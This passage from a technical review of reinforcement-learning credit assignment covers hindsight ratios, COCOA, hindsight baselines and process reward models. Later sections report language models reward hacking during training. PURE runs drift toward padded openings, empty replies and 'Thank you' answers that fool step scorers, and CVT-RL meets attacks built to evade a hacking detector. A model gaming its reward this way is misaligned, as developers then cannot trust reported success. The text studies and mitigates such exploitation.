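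$$\hat A(\text{key}) = 5(1-p), \qquad \hat A(\text{coin}) = p$$

At $p = \tfrac12$ the credits are 2.5 and 0.5 instead of 2 and −2, so the update still favours the key, but at half the correct strength. The two credits become equal at $p = \tfrac56$, and above that the update favours the coin. Even with a perfect hindsight model, the agent would settle on taking the key five times out of six.

In *Would I have gotten that reward?*, Meulemans, Schug and colleagues point out the problem with a similar example. Two actions give rewards of 1 and −2, and the policy takes them with probabilities of two thirds and one third. The true advantages are 1 and −2, but the formula gives $\tfrac13$ and $-\tfrac43$.

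Noise can restore the condition. If the apples' rewards follow a normal distribution, either item can lead to any return, so the formula is exact. But the hindsight model is then hard to learn. A return of 13, which is 10 above the average, raises the key's probability only from 50% to about 55%. Detecting such a small shift takes about as much data as comparing the average returns directly.

### Three small experiments

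Harutyunyan and colleagues tested both versions against an ordinary policy-gradient learner on three small tasks. They trained the hindsight models together with the policies and averaged the results over 100 runs.

In the first task, the agent moves along a chain of states towards a goal, and each step gives a reward of −1. In every state, one action jumps straight to the goal and the other moves one state along. The state-conditioned version learned to take the shortcut faster than the ordinary learner. In a separate test with a fixed policy and 1,000 episodes, its estimate of the shortcut's advantage also stayed more accurate when the policy rarely took the shortcut. The ordinary learner can estimate that advantage only from episodes that contain the shortcut, whereas the hindsight ratio lets the agent also use episodes that reached the goal the long way.

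The second task resembles the key example. The first choice determines whether the final reward is positive or negative, and all the states in between look the same. A learner that bootstrapped from those states failed for the same reason as the critic whose input omits the key. Learning from full returns worked without noise but got worse as the experimenters added random rewards along the way. The state-conditioned version performed best with noise. The return-conditioned version did no better than the ordinary learner because it had to model the noise.

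In the third task, each of two actions usually leads to its own state but sometimes to the other's. The states give noisy rewards that average 1 and 2. Both hindsight versions beat the ordinary learner. When the agent could not observe which state it had reached, the state-conditioned version failed because it had nothing useful to condition on, while the return-conditioned version still beat the ordinary learner.

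The hindsight method's success in the second task depended on the middle states looking the same after either choice. These states therefore carried no information about the first action, so their ratios were 1 and their noisy rewards dropped out. The same ambiguity makes a bootstrapping critic fail.

### When the state records too much

In the key example, the agent carries its item past all 200 apples, so every state along the way shows whether it has the key. Given such a state, $h(\text{key})$ is 1 or 0. Each apple picked while holding the key has a ratio of 2, the same as the opened door, and the apple's reward counts fully toward the key's credit.

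The apples still average out, but they again add noise to the updates. With an apple total of $S$, the update at the first step is $\tfrac12(5+S)$ in a key episode and $-\tfrac12(1+S)$ in a coin episode. These are exactly the updates from full returns without a baseline, and their variance is about 52.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If every sequence of actions leads with certainty to a different state, a slightly simplified version of the state-conditioned method gives the same updates as REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method that multiplies each action's update by the full return. A detailed state is useful for choosing actions, but it makes every earlier action appear necessary for reaching exactly that state. Camera images and other fine-grained observations are often detailed enough to cause this problem.

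Their remedy, Counterfactual Contribution Analysis or COCOA, conditions on a *rewarding outcome* $u$ instead of the state. This can be the reward itself or a description of the object that produced it. The contribution of action $a$ is

$$w(s,a,u) = \frac{P(a\mid s,u)}{\pi(a\mid s)} - 1$$

and each later reward counts towards the action in proportion to $w$. An apple worth 0.7 is equally likely with the key and with the coin, so its contribution is zero. The door's reward of 5 has a contribution of 1 for the key and −1 for the coin. The first-step update is then 2.5 in every key episode and −0.5 in every coin episode. The average is still 1, but the variance falls from about 52 to 2.25. By the earlier standard of two standard errors, 9 episodes are enough instead of about 200, provided that the hindsight model is already accurate.

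The updates are correct on average whenever $u$ contains everything needed to predict the reward. Extra detail in $u$ only adds variance. Meulemans and colleagues prove this for tasks with one decision at the beginning and one reward at the end. In these tasks, using the reward alone as $u$ gives the least variance, using the full state gives more, and REINFORCE gives at least as much as either. They measured the same ordering in a more general set of tree-shaped environments.

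They also tested COCOA on a track with a key at the start, apples along the way and a treasure behind a door 100 steps later. The environment was small enough for them to calculate the true contributions and values exactly. With these exact quantities, COCOA solved the task almost immediately, as fast as a learner with perfect action-values, while both of Harutyunyan and colleagues' versions barely beat REINFORCE. When neural networks learned the quantities instead, COCOA still needed the fewest episodes and beat a critic that learned action-values. As the door moved further away, COCOA's performance stayed fairly stable, while the other methods got worse.

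The COCOA paper attributes the advantage over the critic to how much each has to learn. A critic must predict the sum of all future rewards, including the apples. COCOA has to learn only that the first choice affects the treasure and not the apples, and adding apples doesn't make this harder to learn.

#### Rewards that look alike

Conditioning on the reward causes problems when different objects give the same reward. Suppose that the ten apples in each episode are each worth exactly 5. A key episode then contains eleven rewards of 5 and a coin episode ten, so the probability that a reward of 5 came from a key episode is $11/21$, or about 52%. The average credit is still right, since each reward of 5 contributes a small part of it. But the hindsight model has to distinguish 52% from 50%, and some of the noise from the apples returns.

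Meulemans and colleagues tested this by giving some apples the same value as the treasure. Conditioning on the reward then worked noticeably worse. A second version of COCOA, which conditions on features from a network that predicts rewards, still worked well because the features distinguished apples from treasure.

Another drawback is that the noise returns when the method is combined with a critic. If the learner cuts an episode short and uses a critic to estimate the remaining return, the critic needs the full state as input, so this part of the credit must use the noisier state-conditioned ratios. Harutyunyan and colleagues had proposed such a combination, but Meulemans and colleagues found an error in its proof and derived a corrected formula.

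#### A moving target

The hindsight distribution depends on the policy, so the model goes out of date as the policy changes. Suppose the policy takes the key half the time, and the model has learned that an apple gives no information about the first choice, so it returns 0.5 for the key. The policy then shifts to taking the key 40% of the time. The ratio for an apple becomes $0.5/0.4 = 1.25$ instead of 1. If the apples average 0.1 each, or 20 per episode, the key is falsely credited with $0.25\times20 = 5$ and the coin loses about 3.3. This pushes the policy back towards 50%. If the apples average −0.1, the signs reverse, the errors outweigh the true advantages, and the policy keeps moving towards the coin.

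Small errors in the ratio therefore matter most when there are many irrelevant rewards that don't average to zero. Meulemans and colleagues reduce the problem by giving the hindsight model the current policy's probabilities as an extra input, and prove that this doesn't change the distribution it should learn. In their experiments, COCOA's updates had less noise relative to the true gradient than those of the alternatives, even when its contributions were considerably biased.

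### Noise in the immediate reward

COCOA credits each action with its immediate reward in the usual way, multiplying the reward by $\nabla\log\pi$ for the action taken. This is harmless at the first step of the key example, where the immediate reward has no noise, but *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Ramesh, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can be a serious weakness elsewhere.

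The test is a version of the umbrella problem with 50 steps. The first action determines whether the final reward is 0.02 or −0.02. Every step before the last gives a random reward of −0.08 or 0.12, whatever the agent does. Each random reward changes the probability of the action the agent has just taken. Because one network chooses all the actions, this noise also affects the first decision. COCOA learned slowly even with a perfect hindsight model.

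Ramesh and colleagues' correction, R-HCA, applies the hindsight ratio to the immediate reward too:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k\ge0}\frac{h_k(a\mid s,r_k)}{\pi(a\mid s)}\,r_k\Big]$$

The sum now starts at $k=0$ instead of $k=1$. If a random reward has a ratio of 1 for every action, it raises all the action-values equally and cancels in the update.

They measured the effect in a task with a single choice between two actions, whose rewards average −0.5 and 0.5 with a standard deviation of 5:

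| Probability of the better action | Variance of the update, COCOA | Variance of the update, R-HCA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.99 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 2.17 | 0.01 |

These figures assume a perfect hindsight model, which in this task already encodes which action is better. When both actions are equally likely, the R-HCA update for a reward $r$ is about $r^2/100$. This is never negative, so every episode favours the better action. A high reward is evidence that the better action was taken and counts in its favour, while a negative reward is evidence that the worse action was taken and counts against it. The learner therefore no longer has to find out from the updates which action is better. The variances also leave out the data needed to train the hindsight model.

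The comparison is fairer when the hindsight models have to learn during training. Under this condition, R-HCA still learned the umbrella task faster than COCOA, state-conditioned hindsight and actor-critics with three settings of $\lambda$.

Ramesh and colleagues also varied noise and delay separately. In their game, a fruit falls for 39 steps and the agent has to catch it with a paddle, but the paddle freezes after a set number of moves. An earlier freeze means a longer wait between the last useful action and the result. The agent gets 1 for a catch and −1 for a miss, and it receives random rewards before then.

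| Random rewards | Paddle freezes after 4 moves | Paddle never freezes early |
|---|---|---|
| ±1.5 | R-HCA does well; the actor-critic fails almost entirely | The two are competitive |
| ±0.5 | The actor-critic performs well | R-HCA trails the actor-critic |

R-HCA did about equally well in all these settings, whereas the actor-critic improved a great deal as the task became easier. The benefit of hindsight justified the extra model only when the delay was long and the noise strong. In Lunar Lander, where the agent gets frequent rewards for its speed, tilt and leg contact, all the hindsight methods did much worse than the actor-critic. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that when many factors determine a reward, the model can't isolate the action that produced it.

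They prove that their correction never increases variance in single-choice tasks or when the only reward comes at the end, but it can in other tasks. In one that they construct, every first action gives a reward of 1 and the later reward is −5 or −15. COCOA's noise from the immediate reward partly cancels its noise from the later one, so its variance is 36.2, compared with 44.4 for R-HCA.

### Subtracting luck with a hindsight baseline

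A learner can also use hindsight to improve its baseline. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who plays badly in a football match but wins because her teammate Megan is excellent. An ordinary baseline predicts an even chance of winning, so the victory reinforces all of Alice's mistakes. After the match, Alice knows how good Megan is. A baseline that includes this information predicts a likely win, so Alice's play gets little credit for the result.

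An ordinary baseline must depend only on the state before the action. Mesnard and colleagues prove that it may also depend on a later quantity $\Phi$, provided that $\Phi$ is independent of the action given that state. The update

$$\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,\big(G_t - V(s_t,\Phi_t)\big)$$

is then correct on average, for the same reason as with an ordinary baseline, and the variance of the difference in brackets is never higher than with $V(s_t)$ alone.

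The apple total $S$ in the key example is such a quantity, because it doesn't depend on the first choice. The baseline becomes $3+S$. A key episode gives $5+S-(3+S) = 2$ and a coin episode gives $1+S-(3+S) = -2$. With the half-and-half policy, every episode produces exactly the right update, while the best ordinary baseline leaves a variance of 50.

The method depends on this independence. If $\Phi$ also reveals the item in the agent's hand, the baseline is $5+S$ or $1+S$, both differences are zero, and the agent learns nothing. Mesnard and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness, because all success then looks like chance.

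A subtler leak can do more harm. Suppose $\Phi$ is the reading of a faulty counter that should record the apple total but adds 10 when the agent carries the key. Among episodes with the same reading, those with the key have 10 fewer points from apples and 4 more from the choice itself, so their returns are 6 lower. The key therefore looks bad against a baseline for that reading, and the agent learns to choose the coin. More data would not help, because even a perfectly accurate baseline for each reading would lead to the same error.

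To prevent leaks, Mesnard and colleagues train $\Phi$ to predict the return while keeping a separate classifier from guessing the action from it. They tested this on a task with noisy rewards and a feedback signal that mixed the noise with the agent's action. High noise severely hurt the ordinary learner but had little effect on their method. With very little noise, their method's performance dropped, because $\Phi$ wasn't perfectly independent of the action and the method attributed part of the agent's success to luck. When they relaxed the independence goal, performance fell sharply.

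Their main test is another task with a key, apples and a door. The agent can pick up ten apples, which are all worth 1 in some episodes and all worth 10 in others, and the door gives only 1. For an agent that collects every apple but usually ignores the key, the credit for the first room is as follows:

| | Apples worth 10 | Apples worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary baseline, key and door | 46 | −44 |
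| Ordinary baseline, no key | 45 | −45 |
| Hindsight baseline, key and door | 1 | 1 |
| Hindsight baseline, no key | 0 | 0 |

The agent with the hindsight baseline learned to open the door reliably, while an ordinary actor-critic needed about 3 billion steps to open it 80% of the time. The network that computed $\Phi$ attended mostly to the moments just after the agent picked up an apple and very little to the door, as it should. When all apples were worth 1, the two methods did equally well, while both of Harutyunyan and colleagues' versions struggled.

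### When hindsight credit is causal

The hindsight ratio comes from observed frequencies, which may not reflect causes. Meulemans and colleagues show that the ratio is causal if the state $s$ includes everything that influenced the choice of action. Any remaining variation in the choice is then random, so a difference in outcomes must come from the action. In causal inference terms, conditioning on the state satisfies the back-door criterion because it leaves no common cause that could link the action and the outcome.

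This condition fails when the model has less information than the policy. Suppose the agent knocks on the door 80% of the time when it has the key and 20% when it doesn't, and knocking still has no effect. If the learner records only that the agent is "on the porch", the overall probability of knocking is 50%, but it is 80% among episodes in which the door opened. The ratio is 1.6 and the credit for knocking is $0.5\times0.6\times5 = 1.5$. Knocking is the near predictor again, and it gets credit because the key influences both the knocking and the door. Recording whether the agent has the key brings the ratio back to 1.

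Hindsight ratios would not help with Zhang's counterexample, described at the beginning, in which we can't tell from the logs whether an action helped or hurt. Every episode succeeds, so knowing that an episode succeeded doesn't change the probability of either action. Both ratios are therefore 1 and both actions get zero credit, although switching between them would change the success rate. Adding the missing fact to the logs would not be enough, because that fact always determines which action the agent takes, so the agent never tries the other one in the same situation.

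An action's average effect can also differ from its effect in a particular episode. Suppose a neighbour leaves the door unlocked on 20% of days, and on those days the agent can get the 5 with either item. The key's average advantage is then 1.5. COCOA gives the key the same weight for every opened door, including those that would have opened without it. If a hindsight baseline includes whether the door was locked, the key's credit is 2 on locked days and −0.5 on unlocked days, when the coin would have been better.

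Both methods have the same average, so they favour the same policy. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that COCOA, despite its name, estimates the average effect. Mesnard and colleagues prove that their approach can estimate the action's effect in the particular episode, as far as $\Phi$ describes it, if $\Phi$ is independent of the action and this independence comes from the causal structure rather than numerical coincidence.

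### A language model as its own hindsight model

For a language model that works only with text, the state is the whole text so far. Every sequence of tokens leads to a different state, so Meulemans and colleagues' result applies directly, and conditioning on later states gives nothing better than the full return. Conditioning on the outcome is more useful. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure,

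$$\frac{h(a\mid s,\text{success})}{\pi(a\mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{success}\mid s,a)}{P(\text{success}\mid s)}$$

A step that raises the chance of success from 50% to 60% has a ratio of 1.2 and an advantage of 0.1, which is the change in success rate that VinePPO estimates by sampling new continuations. The hindsight approach needs no new continuations, but it has to estimate $h$ by generalising from other texts because the same text rarely recurs.

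As a shortcut, one could show the language model the outcome and measure how much this raises the probability it assigns to each of its earlier steps. The resulting number looks like a hindsight ratio, but it is based on the model's learned associations about what usually precedes success, not on the frequencies that Bayes' rule requires.

Suppose a software agent writes "all tests pass" near the end of an episode, after the repair is finished. The sentence doesn't affect the outcome, but successful episodes tend to contain it, so conditioning the model on success may raise the sentence's probability from 0.3 to 0.9. The same conditioning may barely change the probability of the decision to open the right file at turn 3. A learner that relies on the model's probability ratio will therefore reinforce the sentence. Failed episodes have a reward of 0 and can't offset this, so the sentence's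 credit is positive on average.

A simple calculation can expose some of these errors. Averaged over outcomes, the hindsight probabilities must equal the original one:

$$P(\text{success}\mid s)\,h(a\mid s,\text{success}) + P(\text{failure}\mid s)\,h(a\mid s,\text{failure}) = \pi(a\mid s)$$

If the agent succeeds half the time from that point, the sentence's probability given failure would have to be $2\times0.3 - 0.9 = -0.3$, which is impossible. The model's judgement therefore can't be a true hindsight distribution.

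Judgements that pass this check may still be wrong, because probabilities can be consistent with each other and still link the outcome to the wrong actions. A stronger test would be to replay from just before the sentence, with and without it, and compare the outcomes.

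## What happens when a learned step-by-step reward is optimised

A process reward model shortens the wait for feedback by scoring each step of a language model's work, such as one line of a mathematical solution. Developers train it in advance and then use its scores as rewards for the language model. The scores only stand in for the true goal, so the language model may learn to raise them without solving more problems.

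### Where the scores come from

Developers can train a process reward model on human judgements, such as those in PRM800K, a public dataset in which people labelled individual steps of mathematical solutions as correct or not. They can instead sample continuations from the end of each step, as VinePPO does, and label the step with the fraction that reach the right answer. This needs a lot of computation but no human labels.

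Human labels measure whether a step is correct, while sampled labels estimate the chance of success from that step. A person would mark a step that only restates the problem as correct, since it contains no mistake. But restating the problem doesn't change the chance of success, so the step's sampled label is high on an easy problem and low on a hard one.

During training, each step's score $r_i$ usually serves as a reward at the step's last token. The learner usually credits each step with the discounted return from that step onwards, minus a baseline.

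Learned step-by-step reward models are good at choosing among finished solutions. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained one on PRM800K and used it to pick the best of 1,024 solutions to each problem in MATH, a set of competition problems. It picked a correct one 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for taking the most common answer and 42.4% for a single attempt. The model that writes the solutions doesn't change during this selection, but reinforcement learning does change it, which can make the reward model's scores less reliable.

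### How the correlation breaks

Suppose a scorer trains on 100 recorded solutions, half of which contain the sentence "Let me check this." Of these, 40 of the 50 with the sentence are right, compared with 10 of the 50 without it. The old policy tended to write the sentence when its work was going well, but writing it has no effect on whether the solution is right. If the scorer relies on the sentence, it predicts success with probability 0.8 when the sentence appears and 0.2 when it doesn't, which is accurate for the old policy.

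The policy now gains 0.6 by writing the sentence, so training makes the sentence more common. Once every solution contains it, 50% of solutions are right, but the scorer still predicts 80%. The sentence is a near predictor, like the porch in the key example, and the new policy has removed the correlation that made it informative.

According to Wang and colleagues, strong optimisation generally pushes a policy towards outputs that were rare in the scorer's training data. The scores for these outputs depend mostly on superficial features that accompanied quality in that data.

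### Why adding up scores rewards padding

Even a scorer that rates every step correctly can create a bad incentive, depending on how the learner combines the scores. Suppose the four steps of a correct solution score 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. A wrong solution has the same scores except for 0.1 on its second step. The policy can also restate the problem any number of times or add a polite remark, and each of these steps scores 0.95 because it contains no error. Before the first step, the chance of success is 0.5.

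| Response | Sum of scores | Minimum score | Change in the chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 3.5 | 0.8 | +0.5 |
| Correct solution with six restatements | 9.2 | 0.8 | +0.5 |
| Wrong solution with six restatements | 8.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| "Thank you" and nothing else | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.5 |

Without discounting, the sum ranks the padded wrong solution far above the plain correct one. More accurate scores would not help, because the restatements contain no errors.

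Scoring a response by its lowest step reward removes the gain from padding and shows which step is wrong. But an extra step can never raise that score, so the policy does best by avoiding any step that might be wrong, and a reply of "Thank you" scores higher than the correct solution.

Rewarding each step by the change in the chance of success ranks all four responses correctly. A restatement leaves the chance unchanged, so it earns no reward, while ending the response without an answer lowers the chance from 0.5 to 0. But the last column uses true probabilities, and a learned estimate might still be 0.5 after "Thank you" if the scorer's input doesn't show that the response is over. The learner would then need a final correction, as in return decomposition.

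### Sum and minimum in practice

Cheng and colleagues compared the sum with the minimum in a method called PURE. If step $w$ has the lowest score, every step up to and including $w$ gets that score as its return, and later steps get zero. To implement this, they multiply each score by a weight that is largest for the lowest scores and then add up the results as usual:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

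As $T$ approaches zero, the total approaches the minimum. Cheng and colleagues set $T$ to 0.1, which leaves a slight reward for padding. With the scores in the table, the correct solution gets 0.85 on its own, 0.89 with six restatements and 0.94 with a hundred. The wrong solution stays at about 0.1 with six restatements, so a bad step still largely determines the total.

The experiments used three Qwen2.5 models, one with 1.5 billion parameters and two with 7 billion, trained on about 8,000 problems from MATH. In the runs that summed the step scores, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. The scorer gave high marks to the opening steps, in which the model thought about how to approach the problem, and low marks to mistakes in the solution that followed. Summing the scores therefore taught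 the model to write the opening and leave out the solution.

With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The best saved versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored as follows:

| Reward | Average of five benchmarks | AMC 2023 | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.5% | 47.5% | 37.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 48.3% | 60.0% | 45.3% |
| Minimum step score only | 49.3% | 60.0% | 45.4% |
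| Minimum step score, plus outcome reward on a tenth of the problems | 53.3% | 82.5% | 46.0% |

(The 49.3% is the published average, but the five published scores average 48.3%.)

Nearly all of the mixed reward's lead comes from AMC 2023, a set of 40 problems, where the model trained with it solved nine more than either of the other two models. On the other four benchmarks, the three models score within a point of each other. The gain in speed is clearer. Runs with step scores needed about 30% as many training steps as runs with the outcome reward to reach the same accuracy on a set of 500 MATH problems.

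The minimum delayed exploitation but didn't prevent it. At training step 270 of the run with step scores alone, the total step score rose while the true success rate fell sharply. The model had begun to answer problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The scorer processes text in order, without access to what comes later, so it rated these answers as harmless first steps even though nothing followed. Cheng and colleagues saw exploitation in every run that relied on step scores alone.

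This scorer reached 57.5 on ProcessBench, which measures how well a model finds the first error in a solution. The best previously reported result was 56.5. But finding errors in ordinary solutions doesn't show that a scorer will stay accurate when a policy is trained against it. An empty response, for example, contains no error to find.

### Fewer steps and endless repetition

The baseline can create a bad incentive too. Cheng and colleagues tried subtracting from each step's score the average score per step of the other responses to the same problem. Suppose every response has a total of 0.8 after the weighting, and the others have four steps each, so their average is 0.2 per step. The first step of an eight-step response gets $0.8 - 8 \times 0.2 = -0.8$, while a one-step response gets $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. The model learned to put its whole solution into one very long step, which defeated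 the purpose of scoring steps. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by computing the baseline per token, with the same maximum length for every response.

Repetition caused the collapse in another run, which used Qwen2.5-7B and doubled step scores. Wrong answers had been long and repetitive for some time without harming training. At step 361, some repetitive answers also reached the right result and received the outcome reward. Training collapsed within about five updates, at step 365.

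Neither reward discouraged the repetition. The answer checker assessed only the final result, and the scorer's training data contained no such patterns. Cheng and colleagues used an automatic measure of repetition to identify repetitive correct answers and gave them an outcome reward of 0. This didn't help much, because the model began repeating itself in ways the measure missed.

### Why DeepSeek did without step scores

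PURE's experiments used small models and only mathematics, but DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reached a similar view of learned rewards while training a much larger model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that DeepSeek used no neural reward model, for steps or for outcomes, on reasoning tasks. The company had found such models susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training, and retraining them would have taken a lot of computation and complicated the process.

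According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history from DeepSeek's report, the company tried process reward models early on. It said it also dropped them because it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.

DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model without step scores, using simple rules that checked the final answer and the format. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, so a strong model can learn long solutions from outcome rewards alone. This doesn't show that step scores would have made the model worse. DeepSeek's reasons for not using them apply more to scorers that judge whether steps are correct than to those that measure progress.

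DeepSeek still used learned reward models for general requests, such as writing tasks, where no rule can check the answer. It added them only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final training stage, because longer use led to reward hacking.

### Paying for progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, report a clear success with learned step rewards. They reward each step for how much it changes the chance of reaching the right answer, and they keep the outcome reward. The chance is that of a second policy, the *prover* $\mu$, which takes over after the step and tries to finish the solution. The credit for a step is

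$$Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha\, A^\mu(s,a)$$

The first term is the policy's chance of success after the step, and the second is the change in the prover's chance, weighted by $\alpha$.

If the policy were its own prover, the credit would be $(1+\alpha)A^\pi(s,a)$ plus a term that cancels like a baseline, so the second term would change the size of the update but not its direction.

The prover also can't be too weak or too strong. Suppose the policy succeeds 20% of the time after a good step and 5% of the time after a bad one. A prover that takes the best of four attempts by this policy succeeds 59% of the time after the good step and 19% after the bad one, so the gap grows from 15 points to about 40. With 100 attempts, the prover almost always succeeds after either step, and the gap shrinks to less than one point. Setlur and colleagues found that a prover weaker than the policy can also help, if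 it succeeds more often after the policy's good steps than after its bad ones.

Models trained to predict the prover's progress were tested on mathematics with Gemma 2 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning with these predictions was more than 6% more accurate than with outcome rewards alone, and it needed a fifth to a sixth as many samples. Earlier scorers trained on sampled continuations had typically improved results by only 1–2%.

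Exploitation is harder in this design than in PURE because the policy gains nothing by restating the problem if the predictions are accurate, and because the outcome reward applies to every problem. But the progress reward can still favour a step that makes the policy less likely to succeed. For example, a step might invoke a theorem that the prover can use and the policy can't, raising the prover's chance of success by 0.4 and lowering the policy's by 0.1. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the step's credit relative to the policy's average step is $-0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = +0.1$, so the update favours it.

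The policy can gain from steps that merely raise the prover's chance of success because each step is credited only with its own change in that chance. If a step were also credited with all the later changes, the total would equal the final outcome minus the prover's chance before the step. The prover's chance would then act only as a baseline, and the policy would gain nothing by raising it. But promising steps in failed solutions would no longer be rewarded, and Setlur and colleagues expect much of the benefit to come from rewarding them. They therefore look for provers whose assessments of steps correlate with the policy's own.

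### How much the outcome reward can protect

An outcome reward protects against exploitation only if it outweighs what the policy can gain from the step scores. When the step scores are summed, no fixed outcome reward is large enough. In the earlier table, it would have to exceed 5 for the plain correct solution to beat the wrong one with six restatements, and 56 if there were 60 restatements. If the step scores are instead combined into a score that always lies between 0 and 1, such as their minimum, an outcome reward of more than 1 ensures that any correct answer beats any wrong one.

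This assumes that every problem has an answer the developers can check. In PURE's mixed runs, only a tenth of the problems had one. If the model solves half of the problems, an outcome reward of 1 adds only 0.05 per problem on average, so an empty answer would still increase the total reward if it raised the step score by more than that. In Cheng and colleagues' run that used the minimum step score, checking a tenth of the problems was enough to keep training stable. Either an empty answer raised the step score by less than 0.05, or training ended before the policy learned to give one. In the run that summed the step scores, checking the same share didn't prevent the collapse at step 25.

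### Retraining the scorer

Retraining the scorer on the new policy's solutions addresses the broken correlation. In the "Let me check this" example, fresh data would lower the prediction for solutions with the sentence from 0.8 to 0.5. However, if every new solution contains the sentence, the data provides no evidence about solutions without it. The scorer may still rate those at 0.2, in which case training would still favour keeping the sentence. The new data therefore has to include some solutions of the kind the policy no longer produces.

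The scorer must also be retrained often enough to keep up with changes in the policy. In PURE, repetition became dominant within about five updates, so retraining every hundred updates would have been too late. The new labels must be correct too, and Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and a scorer that adapt to each other may end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them.

Chen and colleagues point out that the step-level signals used to train agents and those used to evaluate them may share assumptions about what counts as progress. An agent that exploits the training signal would then also score well on the evaluation signal, so the evaluation should include outcomes that neither signal influenced.

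### Making the scores add up to the outcome

Developers can also keep a fixed scorer but make its rewards return-equivalent to the outcome reward. To do this, they reward each step with the change in predicted success and add RUDDER's final correction. If "Let me check this" raises the prediction from 0.2 to 0.8, the policy gains 0.6 at that step, and the correction takes it away at the end.

As in the porch example, this works only if the learner counts the correction in full. The method also assumes that the outcome reward is available for every response and is correct.

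### Testing steps by replay

Researchers can also test a scorer's judgement against what happens when the agent takes a different action. Zhang treats process reward models as predictive stand-ins for credit unless they are calibrated against continuations or interventions. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) builds such a check into training. Its agent answers questions by searching, reading and verifying passages, and scores 1 only if both its answer and its complete list of supporting evidence are correct.

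One method restores the saved state of the agent's tools at selected decisions and replays the episode from there, once with the agent's action and once with an alternative. The difference between the two final scores, $D$, is a noisy but unbiased measure of the action's effect compared with the available alternatives.

Replaying every decision would cost too much, so a learned model first predicts the credit $d$ for each action. The method then replays each action with a known probability $q$ and corrects the prediction where it does so:

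$$\hat\Delta = d + \frac{S}{q}\,(D - d)$$

Here $S$ is 1 if the replay takes place and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model gives a useless search a credit of 0.3, and the method replays one such search in ten. Ignoring the noise in $D$, nine searches keep their 0.3, and the tenth gets $0.3 + 10 \times (0 - 0.3) = -2.7$. The ten credits sum to zero, so the agent gains nothing on average by producing useless searches that the model overrates.

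This requires restoring the saved state exactly, fixing the prediction before the replay, and choosing the alternative without regard to the action the agent took. If the alternative depended on that action, it would act like an action-dependent baseline and bias the update. The corrections can also be large, such as the −2.7, so the method reduces bias but adds noise.

Meng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on questions whose answers require several linked facts. The most informative comparison is with a version that had the same access to replays but used them to train a step scorer, and then used its scores directly as credit:

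| Method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.3% | 29.5% |
| Step scorer trained on replays | 52.5% | 33.0% |
| Predictions corrected by replays | 56.7% | 36.8% |

The corrected version beat the step scorer in all eight pairs of training runs on both tasks. This supports using a learned score as a first guess and correcting it with replays, instead of using it as the reward itself. The advantage took many updates to appear. After a single update from the same starting point and data, the corrected version led a similar step-scoring method by 0.12 and 0.36 points, and neither difference was statistically significant.

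The method took 138 accelerator-hours, compared with 120 for similar training without replays that generated the same number of tokens. At the largest compute budget Meng and colleagues compared on MuSiQue, two other replay methods did better, so the best way to choose which decisions to replay depends on the budget. Their tools ran on a local service that they could restore exactly, and they found no mismatches in almost 40,000 restorations. Exact restoration wouldn't be possible with a live website or after an irreversible action.

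The June 2026 version of *Policy-Conditioned Counterfactual Credit for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning of Long-Horizon Language Agents* measured exploitation directly. Its method, CVT-RL, tested steps by deleting them, changing their wording or evidence, or altering what a tool returned. The measured hacking rate fell from 7.2% to 3.9%. In a separate human audit, the rates were 8.1% for a baseline with the same information and 4.6% for CVT-RL, so the automatic measure had missed some cases. When the researchers added attacks designed to evade the detector, CVT-RL's rate rose to 7.1%. The tests covered simulated household and science tasks and question answering. The revised method tests steps differently, so these rates may not apply to it.

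*CRoS* (2026) points out that if deleting or altering a reasoning step changes the final answer, the model may have relied on that step, or it may just be sensitive to losing information. CRoS instead shuffles the steps and keeps their content. Replaying from a restored state also avoids this problem, because the agent takes a real alternative action and continues from its consequences.

Restoring an earlier state is simpler in purely textual reasoning. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), from Meta, has the model locate the faulty step in a failed solution, return to it and write several new continuations. The outcome rewards of these continuations provide the credit. This method consistently beat GRPO on reasoning benchmarks without a separate scorer. If the model picks the wrong step, it wastes some continuations, but it can't earn reward just by making a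 step look good. *InT* (2026) also has the model find its own mistake, using a reference solution, and propose a corrected step.

All these replays rely on the final check of the outcome. When Meng and colleagues corrupted 20% of the checker's labels during training, their method's score on MuSiQue fell from 36.8% to 30.2%, about the same as the step scorer's 30.1%. They expect wrong labels to be the main cause of failure in real use, since no statistical correction can fix systematically wrong comparisons.

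## Whether better credit assignment increases exploitation of a flawed outcome reward

The credit-assignment methods described so far are mostly meant to make a learner follow the outcome reward more closely. This helps when the reward measures what the designers want, but when it doesn't, the same methods might make the learner better at exploiting it.

### The two arguments

The argument that better credit assignment reduces proxy exploitation has four premises:

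1. Learners pursue near payoffs and near predictors because of credit errors.
2. Better credit assignment removes these errors.
3. Without the errors, the learner pursues the outcome reward.
4. The outcome reward ranks policies as the designers would.

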